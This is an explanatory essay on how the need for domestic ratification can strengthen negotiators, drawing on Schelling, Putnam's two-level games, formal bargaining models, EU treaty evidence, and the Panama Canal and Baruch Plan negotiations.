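# Domestic Ratification as Bargaining Leverage in Technology Control Agreements

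## How needing approval at home can strengthen a negotiator

Domestic ratification is the approval a government needs at home before it can carry out an international agreement. This requirement complicates diplomacy but can also give a negotiator leverage. A negotiator who can show that the legislature would reject a concession has a believable reason to refuse it, and the other side may settle for less. Diplomats have used this argument in disputes over trade and territory and in talks on controlling dangerous technology, including those on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

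The Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s are a well-documented example. The United States ran the canal and the surrounding strip of Panamanian territory, the Canal Zone, under a 1903 treaty that Panama wanted to replace. Any new treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the United States Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could block it. During Gerald Ford's presidency, 37 senators signed a resolution against a new treaty, and the House of Representatives voted 246 to 164 to deny funds for negotiating away American rights in the Canal Zone. Ford's staff noted in a secret paper, now in the Ford Library, that the resolution had disturbed the Panamanians and the House vote had shaken them further.

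American diplomats pointed to the need for Senate approval when negotiating a treaty with Panama. The political scientist Robert Putnam recounts in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that the secretary of state warned Panama several times that the treaty would have to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, wrote to Panama's leader, General Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification.

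Money was the hardest issue. Panama first asked for $1 billion down and $300 million a year. In June 1977 American negotiators in Washington told their Panamanian counterparts that Congress would never approve large payments that canal tolls could not cover, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Panama's foreign minister the same thing in Grenada. Sol Linowitz, one of the two chief American negotiators, observed in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1977) that nobody had coordinated the two messages, but that Panama would very likely assume they were coordinated. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1977) reported that by late July Panama had lowered its request to $460 million at the start and $150 million a year. Soon afterwards, *Memorandum From Ambassador at Large (Bunker) and Panama Canal Treaty Co-Negotiator (Linowitz)* reported to Carter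 that Panama had dropped its "excessive demands" and was close to the American offer. The two governments settled on 30 cents per ton of shipping, $10 million a year from tolls, and up to $10 million more in years when revenue allowed. Carter could therefore assure legislators in *Letter From President Carter to the Members of the United States Congress* that the package required no appropriations. A further $295 million in credits and guarantees stayed outside the treaty.

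The sequence fits the argument about leverage, but it does not prove that the Senate caused the result. In July Panama's ambassador had warned that the talks would almost inevitably break down unless Carter wrote to Torrijos personally. But Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, noted in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that an intelligence report suggested Torrijos was ready to conclude an agreement. Torrijos also needed a treaty for Panama's economic future, as Linowitz had recognised, and might have accepted similar terms without a warning about the Senate. The American warning was true, since the Senate approved the first of the two canal treaties with only one vote more than the minimum. The vote on March 16, 1978 was 68 to 32, according to the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President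 Carter and General Torrijos*.

### Thomas Schelling and the power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why this sort of weakness can help a negotiator. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had thought of the idea in graduate school and then seen it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe.

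Schelling's essay deals with the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement, and each side knows that the other would accept something worse than it is asking for. Logic alone does not determine where in that range they will settle. Schelling argued that a side that cannot retreat has the advantage, provided the other side can see that it cannot.

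He illustrated the point with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If he just announces that he will pay no more, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the best price in the range because he gave up his freedom to pay more.

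Schelling applied the same reasoning to the American government. If the executive branch is free to make the best arrangement it can, its negotiating partners may believe that it would sooner concede than end the talks. If a statute fixes its position and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change the law, its partners can see that its negotiators are unable to concede. Negotiators in this position have *tied hands*, whether someone else imposed the limit or they arranged it themselves. The *Schelling conjecture* is the claim that such a limit gets a negotiator better terms. Later scholars examined it with formal models.

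The source of a constraint matters for trust. A law that Congress has already passed restricts the executive whatever the negotiator wants. In other cases the negotiator helps to create the constraint. Schelling described union officials who persuade their members, before wage talks, that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2 an hour. The officials thereby give up their own power to prevent a strike. He saw governments do something similar when their representatives make public statements that arouse opinion against any concession. A negotiator who faces no constraint may also claim that the legislature would refuse. Negotiators can describe all three situations in the same words, but Schelling thought that true statements have an advantage because convincing evidence for them is easier to find.

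A counterpart can sometimes undermine even a real commitment. The house seller could threaten to sell at $16,000 unless the third party accepts a modest sum to cancel the bet. Foreign governments do something similar when they lobby a legislature directly, and Putnam cites Japanese officials visiting members of Congress to do this. A leader who stakes a reputation on refusing to concede needs an audience that can see both the opening position and the final terms, so a counterpart without such an audience may insist on secret talks. Governments also differ in how well they can commit themselves this way, because public opinion can constrain democracies and dictatorships to different degrees.

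Schelling warned mainly of deadlock. If a negotiator commits to a fixed position "beyond the ability of the other to concede", the talks fail even though both sides would have preferred a deal. The danger grows when both use the tactic. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each able to make a binding final offer by signing a letter. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both are bound to incompatible terms.

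### Robert Putnam's two levels

Schelling treated domestic constraints mainly as a bargaining tactic, while Putnam asked how they work in general, including when nobody planned them. Putnam described diplomacy as a *two-level game*, in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home who must approve the result. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at the international level (Level I), and each country decides whether to accept it at the domestic level (Level II). The two stages overlap in practice, because negotiators consult at home before they start and bargain with the likely verdict in mind.

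Putnam used *ratification* to mean any decision at home, formal or informal, needed to approve or carry out an agreement. A *ratifier* is a person or body whose approval is needed. This may be a senate, or a body such as the Japanese military, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. Trade unions can also be ratifiers. If they refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has in effect failed. The *ratification constraint* is the limit that a ratifier's likely refusal places on what the negotiator can agree to.

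Both countries must approve the same text, so a ratifier can only vote for or against it. An amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. Carter faced this constraint after he and Torrijos had signed the canal treaties. The editorial notes to a later *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* quote his diary for October 1977, where he saw no possibility of ratification unless the two governments clarified the American right to protect the canal. He and a group of senators approved a clarifying statement, but they needed Torrijos to join it.

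Ratifiers compare an agreement with the *no-agreement outcome*, not with an ideal treaty. The no-agreement outcome is what each side is left with if the talks fail or someone rejects the agreement at home. A country's *win-set* is the set of all agreements its ratifiers would approve. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. Before the Falklands war of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. However, a negotiator with a large win-set is easier to press for concessions, since the other side knows that worse terms would still pass. A small win-set helps a negotiator get better terms but makes reaching any agreement less likely.

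Putnam named three things that determine the size of a win-set.

People who lose little if the talks fail are harder to satisfy, so the range of deals that can be ratified at home (the win-set) shrinks as their influence grows. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they do make. It also matters whether the ratifiers want the same thing. Nobody in Washington complained that the Panama Canal treaty would pay Panama too little, and Americans differed mainly over how much they would risk for better terms. In such disputes, a negotiator can cite the hawks' opposition when asking for more.

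When groups at home want opposite things, agreement can be easier to reach. In Putnam's illustration there are two possible deals, X and Y. Of the ratifiers, 45 percent would accept only X, another 45 percent would accept only Y, and the remaining 10 percent prefer Y but would accept either. Each deal would win 55 percent in a vote against no agreement, so both are in the win-set. If instead 90 percent would accept only X and the other 10 percent would still accept either, only X can pass, so the negotiator for the more united country has less to offer.

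A rule that requires two-thirds of the votes almost always produces a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, because the leader can count on more votes for a wider range of deals. Putnam concluded that leaders who are secure at home may therefore be weak abroad. An entrenched dictatorship's diplomats have a harder time than a democracy's arguing that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal.

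**The negotiators' own strategies.** A leader can widen the win-set with a *side payment*, a benefit given to a ratifier or another party to win support for an agreement. During the canal debate, Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements. A small favour to an undecided senator can do more than a large one to a committed supporter, because it can change a vote. A leader can also narrow the win-set by rousing opinion against concessions, but people who have heard for months that a compromise would be shameful may not accept one later.

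Each negotiator also has an interest in the other's success at home. In a telephone call on August 24, 1977, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1977), Carter asked Torrijos to help bring Latin American leaders to the signing ceremony because their presence would help with the Senate. Torrijos replied that he would cooperate in any way necessary to see the treaty ratified. The United States had used the Senate as an argument against Panama's demands two months earlier, but by August both leaders needed the Senate's approval.

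### The argument in numbers

Suppose countries A and B are bargaining over a number between 0 and 100. A wants a high number and B a low one. A's ratifier accepts 40 or more, and B's ratifier accepts 70 or less, so any number from 40 to 70 would pass in both countries. Assume for simplicity that the negotiators settle on the midpoint, 55.

Now raise the lowest number that A's ratifier will accept, perhaps because A's constitution requires a larger majority. Nothing else changes.

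| Lowest number A's ratifier accepts | Overlap with B | Agreed number | What B gets (100 minus the number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 70 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 to 70 | 65 | 35 |
| 75 | none | no deal | 30 |

With the threshold at 60, A gains ten points without offering anything in return. Raising it to 75 prevents an agreement, because B's ratifier will allow A no more than 70. B gets 30 points without a deal, so giving A more than 70 would leave B worse off than walking away. Putnam drew the same progression as a line with a shrinking overlap.

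So far B has taken for granted that A's ratifier will approve whatever A signs. Suppose B thinks that there is a 30 percent chance of rejection. Suppose also that a rejected deal would cost B 12 points compared with never having signed, because B may already have revealed its lowest terms, used up political support at home or begun to carry out its side. Rejection would then leave B with 18. At an agreed number of 65, the expected value of signing is:

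0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 18 = 24.5 + 5.4 = 29.9

B gets 30 by staying out, so it walks away, even though 65 lies inside both win-sets and A may be sincere.

The better A's terms, the less risk of rejection B will accept. If A gets 65 points, B won't sign once the chance of rejection passes about 29 percent. If A got 55 and B got 45, B would sign until the chance passed about 56 percent. A can try to win B back by taking fewer points. If the risk is 40 percent, A has to come down to 62. Once the risk passes about 45 percent, B will sign only if A takes fewer than 60, which A's ratifier would refuse, so no deal is possible. Putnam argued more generally that uncertainty about ratification in A lowers the value of the agreement to B, and that B will ask for more in compensation. He added that B has a reason to exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

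### Broken promises and bad faith

Putnam used the term *involuntary defection* for a government's failure to keep a promise because its ratifiers reject it. In the more familiar voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but chooses not to. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress declined to do so. The roles were later reversed when the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to President Richard Nixon.

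Congress responded to the American Selling Price affair with a 1974 trade law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements. The law made American promises more reliable but, by the same reasoning, reduced the leverage that American negotiators had drawn from an unpredictable Congress.

A government that has changed its mind about an agreement can blame its legislature, and foreign officials often cannot tell whether the excuse is true. Putnam found that the negotiators at a 1978 summit in Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 shows how misleading the outside view can be. In Putnam's reading, the best evidence is that perhaps 80 percent of the United States Senate favoured the treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador,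 "I shall consent to nothing," and the Senate never approved the treaty. From the outside, this looks like a plain case of a legislature overruling a president.

Negotiators are tempted to understate their win-sets, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. Each knows more about politics at home than the other side does, so such claims sound plausible, and the other side can seldom check them. One experienced British diplomat called complaints about domestic constraints the natural way to open a tough negotiation. During the 1954 talks on the disputed city of Trieste, Italy's weak government told him that it could lose the next election unless it got something. By his account, the Italians used this argument two or three times, and it nearly always worked.

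Overstating domestic opposition can backfire. If A insists that its legislature is hostile and erratic, B may believe it and conclude that the legislature will reject this deal too. A reputation for winning approval at home, by contrast, strengthens a negotiator. Robert Strauss was the chief American trade negotiator of the late 1970s, and Putnam attributed much of his strength abroad to his having shown that he could win support from Congress and industry.

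### Carter and Schmidt at Bonn

Putnam advised negotiators to convince the other side that the proposed deal is certain to pass, and that a deal slightly better for the other side probably would not. He called a win-set with such a sharp edge "kinky". In the numerical example, A would want B to think that a deal giving A 65 points is sure to pass but one giving A 64 is not. B would then compare a sure 35 points with 30 and sign.

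The Bonn summit of 1978, a meeting of the leading Western economies, was his main example. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies. They complained about American oil imports, and the Germans wanted Carter to end the price controls that kept American oil below the world price. Congress had blocked decontrol under Nixon and Ford and was blocking it again. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, to Bonn before the summit. Then, in a long private conversation, Carter persuaded Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible. Byrd presumably helped with both points, since he could speak about the Senate with more authority than any diplomat.

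The leaders agreed on a package. Schmidt promised additional stimulus worth 1 percent of West Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Carter promised to decontrol oil prices by the end of 1980. West Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter, which exposed them to the same loss that makes B hesitate in the example. In April 1979 Carter ordered gradual decontrol by administrative action, which brought American prices up to world levels by October 1981. His domestic advisers had won a delay until after the 1980 election, but Putnam still counted the promise as substantially kept.

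Carter could act on oil without a vote in Congress, so Congress may never have constrained him much. Some of the strongest resistance came from his own political aides, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil. Schmidt faced real opposition to a stimulus from his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank. But he favoured the stimulus himself, and he used the summit to get a policy that he might never have won at home. In public he acted reluctant throughout, and most of the American officials who bargained with his government did not realise he was using the summit this way.

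## When a constraint helps and when it backfires

Schelling and Putnam both argued that a small win-set can get a negotiator better terms, but neither worked out exactly when. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tried to do so with formal models. Each model specifies the players, the order in which they move, what they want and what they know about one another. The modeller then derives what the players will do if each acts in their own interest. Some models support the Schelling conjecture. In others, a ratification constraint makes no difference or leaves the negotiator worse off than having no ratifier.

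### Deals that a small win-set rules out

In the earlier example of bargaining over a number between 0 and 100, A's ratifier wanted more of the same thing A's negotiator wanted. A stricter ratifier therefore ruled out only deals the negotiator disliked, up to the point where no deal was possible. But ratifiers often want something different from the negotiator. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a smaller win-set may then rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones, so its size alone does not determine whether the negotiator gains.

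*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) gives the example of a draft treaty covering two issues, X and Y. Two of a country's three ratifiers must approve it. They would reject a treaty on both issues but approve one on X alone. If the government wants only X, the ratifiers help it, because it can tell its partners that Y must be dropped. If it wants both, the same ratifiers make it give up Y. A president who wants an arms treaty with strict inspections would be in this weaker position if senators refused to admit foreign inspectors.

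In 1999 Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins worked through every possible arrangement of preferences in a simple two-level game with complete information. They found that a ratifier can help or hurt either negotiator, or both. In some arrangements, a ratifier helps a negotiator who bargains weakly but would hurt one who bargains well. Hug and König concluded that general predictions are of little use in empirical work, and that researchers should build a model to fit the negotiation they are studying.

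### What the other side knows

Keisuke Iida published one of the first formal versions of Putnam's argument in 1993. In his model, two negotiators divide a fixed sum between their countries, and a ratifier then votes for or against the result. The ratifier can influence the talks only by setting the lowest share it will accept. Iida studied what happens when the players are uncertain about this constraint.

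In Iida's 1996 model, each country has several domestic ratifiers, and each ratifier requires the country to receive some minimum share. The ratifier whose minimum is in the middle decides the vote. Iida found that incomplete information about ratifiers is crucial for explaining involuntary defection. Negotiators who knew exactly what would pass would have little reason to sign a deal that would fail. When both countries had constraints, they tended to reach fairly equal deals. He also found that polling people before the talks, or letting negotiators reopen a deal, could tighten the constraint. People who expect their answer to affect the next offer have a reason to seem harder to please than they are.

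In Jongryn Mo's 1994 model, the players divide a dollar four ways, and a domestic player can reject one division in the hope of proposing another or receiving a better offer. If a government's domestic rivals would demand a lot from the foreign side, the foreign side has less to gain by waiting and will accept worse terms now. But Mo also found that when one domestic actor has a veto, making that actor more demanding can hurt the negotiator. Humphreys re-examined the model and found that both effects depended on the possibility that a ratifier would replace the negotiator, and that the ratifier had no effect without it.

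Hug and König, summarizing this literature, report that negotiators generally have the advantage when the other side only partly knows their constraints. They can then exaggerate those constraints. But in a model with constraints on both sides, a negotiator who faces a strict ratifier and cannot prove it may do badly.

### When both sides have ratifiers

Most early models included a ratifier for only one negotiator, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, included one for each. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. Tarar treated this as a generalised version of the Schelling conjecture.

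A simple example, with numbers that are not Tarar's, shows why. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points and would split them evenly if neither had a ratifier. A's ratifier insists on at least 65, and B's ratifier insists on at least 30, which is less than the 50 B would get in an even split. If B knows what A's ratifier requires, it offers A 65 straight away, because 35 points are better than none. B ends up 15 points worse off than in an even split, and A gains those points, because B's ratifier was not demanding enough to protect B. Had B's ratifier insisted on 45, the two demands would have totalled 110 and there would have been no deal.

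Now suppose B cannot tell whether A's ratifier really insists on 65 or would accept 50. B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the demand is real. B can open by offering either 65 or 50. If A refuses 50, B can still offer 65 in the next round, but the delay cuts the value of any agreement by 30 percent.

Opening with 65 gives B a certain 35 points. Opening with 50 gives B 50 points if A's ratifier is flexible, and 24.5 (70 percent of 35) if it is not. The expected value is:

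0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 24.5 = 30 + 9.8 = 39.8

B therefore opens by offering A 50 points. If A's constraint is real, A has to refuse, and the 65 points it gets in the next round are worth only 45.5.

| Situation | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a ratifier | 50 | 50 |
| A's ratifier insists on 65, and B knows it | 65 | 35 |
| A's ratifier insists on 65, but B doubts it | 45.5 | 24.5 |

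When A's constraint is real but B doubts it, both sides end up worse off than if A had no ratifier. Tarar found a similar outcome in his model. With incomplete information, the opposite of the Schelling conjecture can occur, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had a constraint.

In the example, both sides would benefit from proof that the demand is real. B would open with 65 if it thought this was more than about 59 percent likely. A would then get 65 instead of 45.5, and B would get 35 instead of 24.5.

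The result also depends on how much delay reduces the value of a deal. If the reduction were only 10 percent, 65 points would still be worth 58.5 to A in the next round, so A would gain from its constraint even though B had doubted it. But a negotiator with a flexible ratifier could also gain by refusing 50 and holding out for 65. B would therefore learn nothing from a refusal, and would have to decide whether to concede 65 points to a constraint that might not exist. Tarar likewise found that incomplete information can eliminate the advantage of a high constraint but does not always do so.

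### Ratifiers who hold out for a better offer

After a legislature rejects an agreement, the governments may negotiate a different text, and legislators may vote no because they expect this. Humphreys built a model of ratifiers who think ahead in this way.

The players are two negotiators and one ratifier, who all know one another's preferences. One negotiator makes an offer. If the other accepts, the ratifier votes on it. If the other negotiator or the ratifier refuses, the second negotiator makes an offer in the next round, and the two take turns until everyone agrees. All three prefer any deal to none, and prefer it sooner. In most earlier models such a ratifier would have no influence, because it would approve anything the negotiators signed.

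Humphreys found that the ratifier has influence if it would rather wait a round for one negotiator's offer than approve the other's offer now. That influence usually helps the negotiator whose offer the ratifier prefers and hurts the other, regardless of who moves first.

His formula for dividing a dollar shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each negotiator values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, the negotiator who moves first keeps about 53 cents and offers the second negotiator 47. Now suppose the second negotiator needs approval from a ratifier who receives a small part of whatever that negotiator wins. The ratifier is more patient and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents. The second negotiator's side now gets about 66 cents, because the first negotiator has to offer enough to satisfy the ratifier and is in effect bargaining with the ratifier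 directly.

The ratifier makes no difference if it is less patient than its own negotiator, or if it gets nothing from the deal and so gains nothing by holding out. A legislature therefore gives a negotiator leverage in this model only if legislators care about the terms and are patient enough to wait for better ones.

What the ratifier wants also matters. Humphreys found that negotiators benefit from ratifiers who take a more extreme position on the issues that divide the two governments. But negotiators lose from ratifiers who disagree with them on issues where the governments agree, because the other side can then win the ratifier's approval with something the negotiator doesn't want. For example, a president might ask for arms cuts, and the foreign government might instead offer a trade concession that appeals to senators but that the president never asked for.

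In one of his examples, this leaves both negotiators worse off. They disagree about one issue but want the same outcome on a second, where the ratifier wants the opposite. One negotiator wins the ratifier's approval by giving way on the second issue, which hurts that negotiator little but the other a good deal. The value of the agreement falls from 9 to 8.3 for one negotiator and from 10 to 9.7 for the other. Both lose only when they are very impatient and there is little room for compromise between their positions.

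Humphreys assumed that failure leaves everyone worse off, including the ratifier. In a 2005 model, Tarar instead assumed that legislators receive a payoff if they refuse to ratify. He found that constraints can help a president but harm a prime minister, whose own constituency benefits from only part of what the country wins. Humphreys showed that the harm to prime ministers depended on that payoff. Without it, the constraint had no effect on a prime minister's bargaining.

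### Elections as a constraint

Many international agreements never go to a formal vote, but leaders still have to answer for them at the next election. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff included elections and divided government, in which the executive and the legislature want different policies, in their 1997 model of trade talks. The players in their model care about the policies themselves, not only about their share of a fixed sum.

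Another 1997 model, by Hayes and Smith, has no ratifier. Instead, voters can replace the negotiator with someone who can then change the deal. The negotiator can warn the other side that a bad deal will bring a more hawkish successor to power, which works much like a warning that the legislature will reject the deal. But a strong rival at home can also hurt the negotiator without improving the terms.

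In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) went further, showing that the result depends on how voters judge their leaders. In their model, a foreign government demands a concession, and the leader accepts or refuses. Voters then choose between a dove and a hawk, and the winner can make a deal if there is none or try to renegotiate an existing one. In their main example, the foreign government can demand a moderate concession of one-third or a large one of two-thirds. A dove would accept either if the election did not matter, but a hawk would accept only one-third.

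Voters who judge leaders by what they have already delivered compare the deal with having none. The results are different when voters look ahead and ask what each candidate would do after the election:

- If the large concession is in force, only the hawk can credibly threaten to leave the agreement. Voters therefore expect the hawk to get the concession reduced and the dove to keep it.
- If there is no agreement, voters expect the hawk to concede one-third and the dove two-thirds.
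- If the moderate concession is in force, both candidates would keep it, so it gives voters no reason to prefer either of them.

With these numbers, the hawk's chance of winning is 44 percentage points higher under the large concession, and 33 points higher with no agreement, than under the moderate concession. A hawk who badly wants to stay in office may therefore reject a moderate deal that would benefit both countries, or even sign a worse deal than a dove would. When a leader refuses a foreign government's reasonable offer, the reason may be an election strategy rather than a limit on what the country would accept.

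### Constraints that leaders create for themselves

Leaders can also constrain themselves by promising voters a certain result, as Schelling's union officials did with their members. In a 2005 model by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, each leader can make a public demand before the talks. A leader who later settles for less is hurt politically at home, and the other side knows this. Leventoğlu and Tarar found that a public commitment gives a leader leverage if backing down would be politically damaging.

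A public promise can give a leader leverage, but it can backfire when both leaders make one. Suppose two leaders are dividing 100 points and would otherwise split them evenly. Each loses half a point of support at home for every point by which the result falls short of a public promise. If only one of them promises to win 60, that leader can get 60 and leave the other with 40. If both promise 60, neither has an advantage and they split the points evenly, so each falls 10 points short and loses 5 points of support at home.

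| | B makes no promise | B promises 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no promise | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| A promises 60 | A 60, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

A and B each do better by making the promise, whatever the other does. So both promise 60 and get 45 each, when they could have had 50 each by keeping quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Leventoğlu and Tarar found that it arises when the two leaders would face fairly similar penalties for breaking a promise. They saw it as a reason for governments to negotiate in secret, since leaders who make no public demands avoid this trap.

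Leaders can usually choose whether to make a public promise, but their constitution sets the majority needed for ratification. A counterpart therefore has reason to treat the two constraints differently, because a leader who stirred up opinion at home may sometimes be able to calm it again.

### Evidence from negotiations

Evans, Jacobson and Putnam's *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) brought together eleven studies of negotiations on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. Hug and König judged that these studies gave hardly any general support to Putnam's basic hypothesis. They thought Hammond and Prins's results might partly explain this, since the effect of a constraint depends so much on what each actor wants. The finding does not rule out that a constraint helped in particular cases, such as the canal talks with Panama.

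More recent work on war also suggests that governments seldom tie their own hands on purpose. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that states making threats prefer to keep the option of backing down, because a threat they could not withdraw might drag them into a disastrous war. In his view, Schelling's ideas about tying hands lack even anecdotal support in this area. He uses the same argument to explain why the United States withdrew its military advisers from Ukraine shortly before the war there. Governments might be more willing to tie their hands in treaty talks, because a negotiator who cannot concede usually loses only an agreement, though that agreement could be one that prevents a war.

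The best statistical evidence comes from the European Union. In 1997 its 15 member states negotiated the Treaty of Amsterdam, which changed the Union's powers in areas such as immigration, employment and foreign policy. Every government had to agree to the treaty, and every country then had to ratify it. The vote needed for ratification ranged from a simple majority in the British parliament to five-sixths in the Danish parliament, which fell short, so Denmark held a referendum.

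Hug and König found that the negotiators began with an ambitious package of 79 issues, dropped 39 and agreed changes on the other 40. Seven of the 15 governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, had been closer to the existing rules than to the original package, but all 15 were closer to the final treaty than to the existing rules. The governments dropped the most where resistance was strongest. On new policies such as energy and tourism, 14 of the 15 preferred to leave things as they were, and the treaty left out eight of the nine proposals.

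To measure the effect of ratifiers, Hug and König estimated what each parliament would accept. They inferred each party's views from opinion surveys of its supporters, then worked out which party's votes would decide ratification in each country. For every government, they calculated how much closer the final treaty came to what that government wanted than the original package did, counting each issue as up to one point.

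Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75, although their overall preferences were fairly similar. Belgium and Italy, which had wanted much of the original package, ended up worse off. Hug and König compared these gains and losses with the number of broad issue areas in which the government, the decisive party in parliament, or both preferred the existing rules.

| Who preferred the existing rules in an issue area | Average gain for each such area | Standard error |
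|---|---|---|
| Both government and parliament | 11.58 | 4.86 |
| Government only | 5.88 | 3.38 |
| Parliament only | 5.66 | 2.09 |

These results support the Schelling conjecture. A government that disliked a proposal did better if its parliament disliked it too. The two effects are roughly additive (5.88 + 5.66 = 11.54), so a reluctant parliament added nearly six points whether or not the government also disliked the proposal.

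With only 15 countries, the estimates are imprecise, and the standard error implies that the combined effect could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 22. Hug and König also had to weight every issue equally because they had no data on how much each government cared about it. They assumed that all the negotiators had the same broad knowledge of what each parliament would accept. This may have been reasonable for governments that bargain constantly, but it would be harder to defend for rivals that know little about each other's politics.

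The study is also limited in the kinds of leverage it can detect. The talks consisted largely of removing items from a long list, and any government could block the whole treaty, so the reluctant countries gained by keeping things out. This is good evidence that a constraint can help a government avoid a commitment, but weaker evidence that it can make other countries do things they would rather not do, such as pay money or accept inspections.

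Slapin (2006), in *Who Is Powerful?*, tested rival explanations of the Amsterdam Treaty. He found that large states had no more bargaining strength than the average member, while ratification constraints seemed to give states power. States that wanted less integration also appeared to do better than those that wanted more. For example, the larger states wanted to change the voting weights in the Council of Ministers, where governments vote on European laws. Nine smaller states preferred the existing weights, and the treaty kept those weights. Slapin's results agree with those of Hug and König, but both studies examined Amsterdam, so they do not show that the effect holds for other treaties.

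The effect is harder to find in ordinary European legislation. *Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) compared how well different bargaining models predicted the outcomes of legislative talks. Adding domestic constraints to the standard model, in various ways, did not improve its predictions much. The most accurate model combined domestic institutions with ideological differences. Models that relied on ideology alone, or on whether a government had made threats, did rather poorly. Threats may be a poor guide because a government can make them without facing any domestic constraint.

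Bailer and Schneider describe a dispute over chocolate in which domestic pressure won Belgium and France time, but only some of what they wanted. Along with the Netherlands, they opposed a law that would let manufacturers use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. The Belgian and French governments were under heavy pressure from their chocolate industries and managed to delay the law for years. In the end the European Parliament accepted the vegetable fats, along with special rules for British and Irish milk chocolate, and added only a requirement that the fats come from developing countries.

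The theory would predict this difference between treaties and ordinary laws. National parliaments had to approve the Treaty of Amsterdam, and one refusal could have stopped it. They do not ratify ordinary European laws, many of which can pass even if a few governments oppose them. A minister who says that parliament will never accept such a law may be telling the truth, but the other governments may not need that minister's vote.

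### Conditions for using the tactic

The models and the European evidence suggest five conditions under which a ratification constraint should get a negotiator better terms.

1. The constraint is real. The ratifier would refuse the concession, and the negotiator could not carry out the agreement without the ratifier's approval. Vote counts, existing laws and earlier refusals are better evidence of this than the negotiator's own warnings.
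2. The other side can see the constraint. Otherwise it may make a low offer to test whether the constraint exists, and both sides may lose from the delay. It helps if the other side can check the claim for itself, for example by talking to legislators.
3. The other side has room to concede. Its own ratifiers must be willing to approve terms better for the constrained negotiator than the ones on the table. If they are not, even a true warning can only end the talks.
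4. The other side is less constrained itself. Two negotiators with equally strict ratifiers may end up with equal terms or with no deal. If both have made large public promises, they may each do worse than if they had kept quiet.
5. Failure would hurt the other side more. A government that can live with the no-agreement outcome has little reason to pay for a treaty just because a foreign legislature is difficult.

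## Bernard Baruch and the Senate, 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the offer on June 14 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, whose twelve members included the Soviet Union. Any resulting treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, then 64 of 96 members.

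The most disputed part of Baruch's plan would have stopped the great powers from using their vetoes in the UN Security Council to block punishment of a country that broke the treaty. The Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell later blamed Congress, which he said had insisted on clauses that the Soviet Union would not accept. If he was right, the Senate was a real constraint and helped prevent a deal. But Baruch may have wanted the clause himself, and Soviet leaders might have rejected any plan the Americans could have offered.

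### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The plan began as a technical study. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how to control atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power and development agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The State Department published their findings in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

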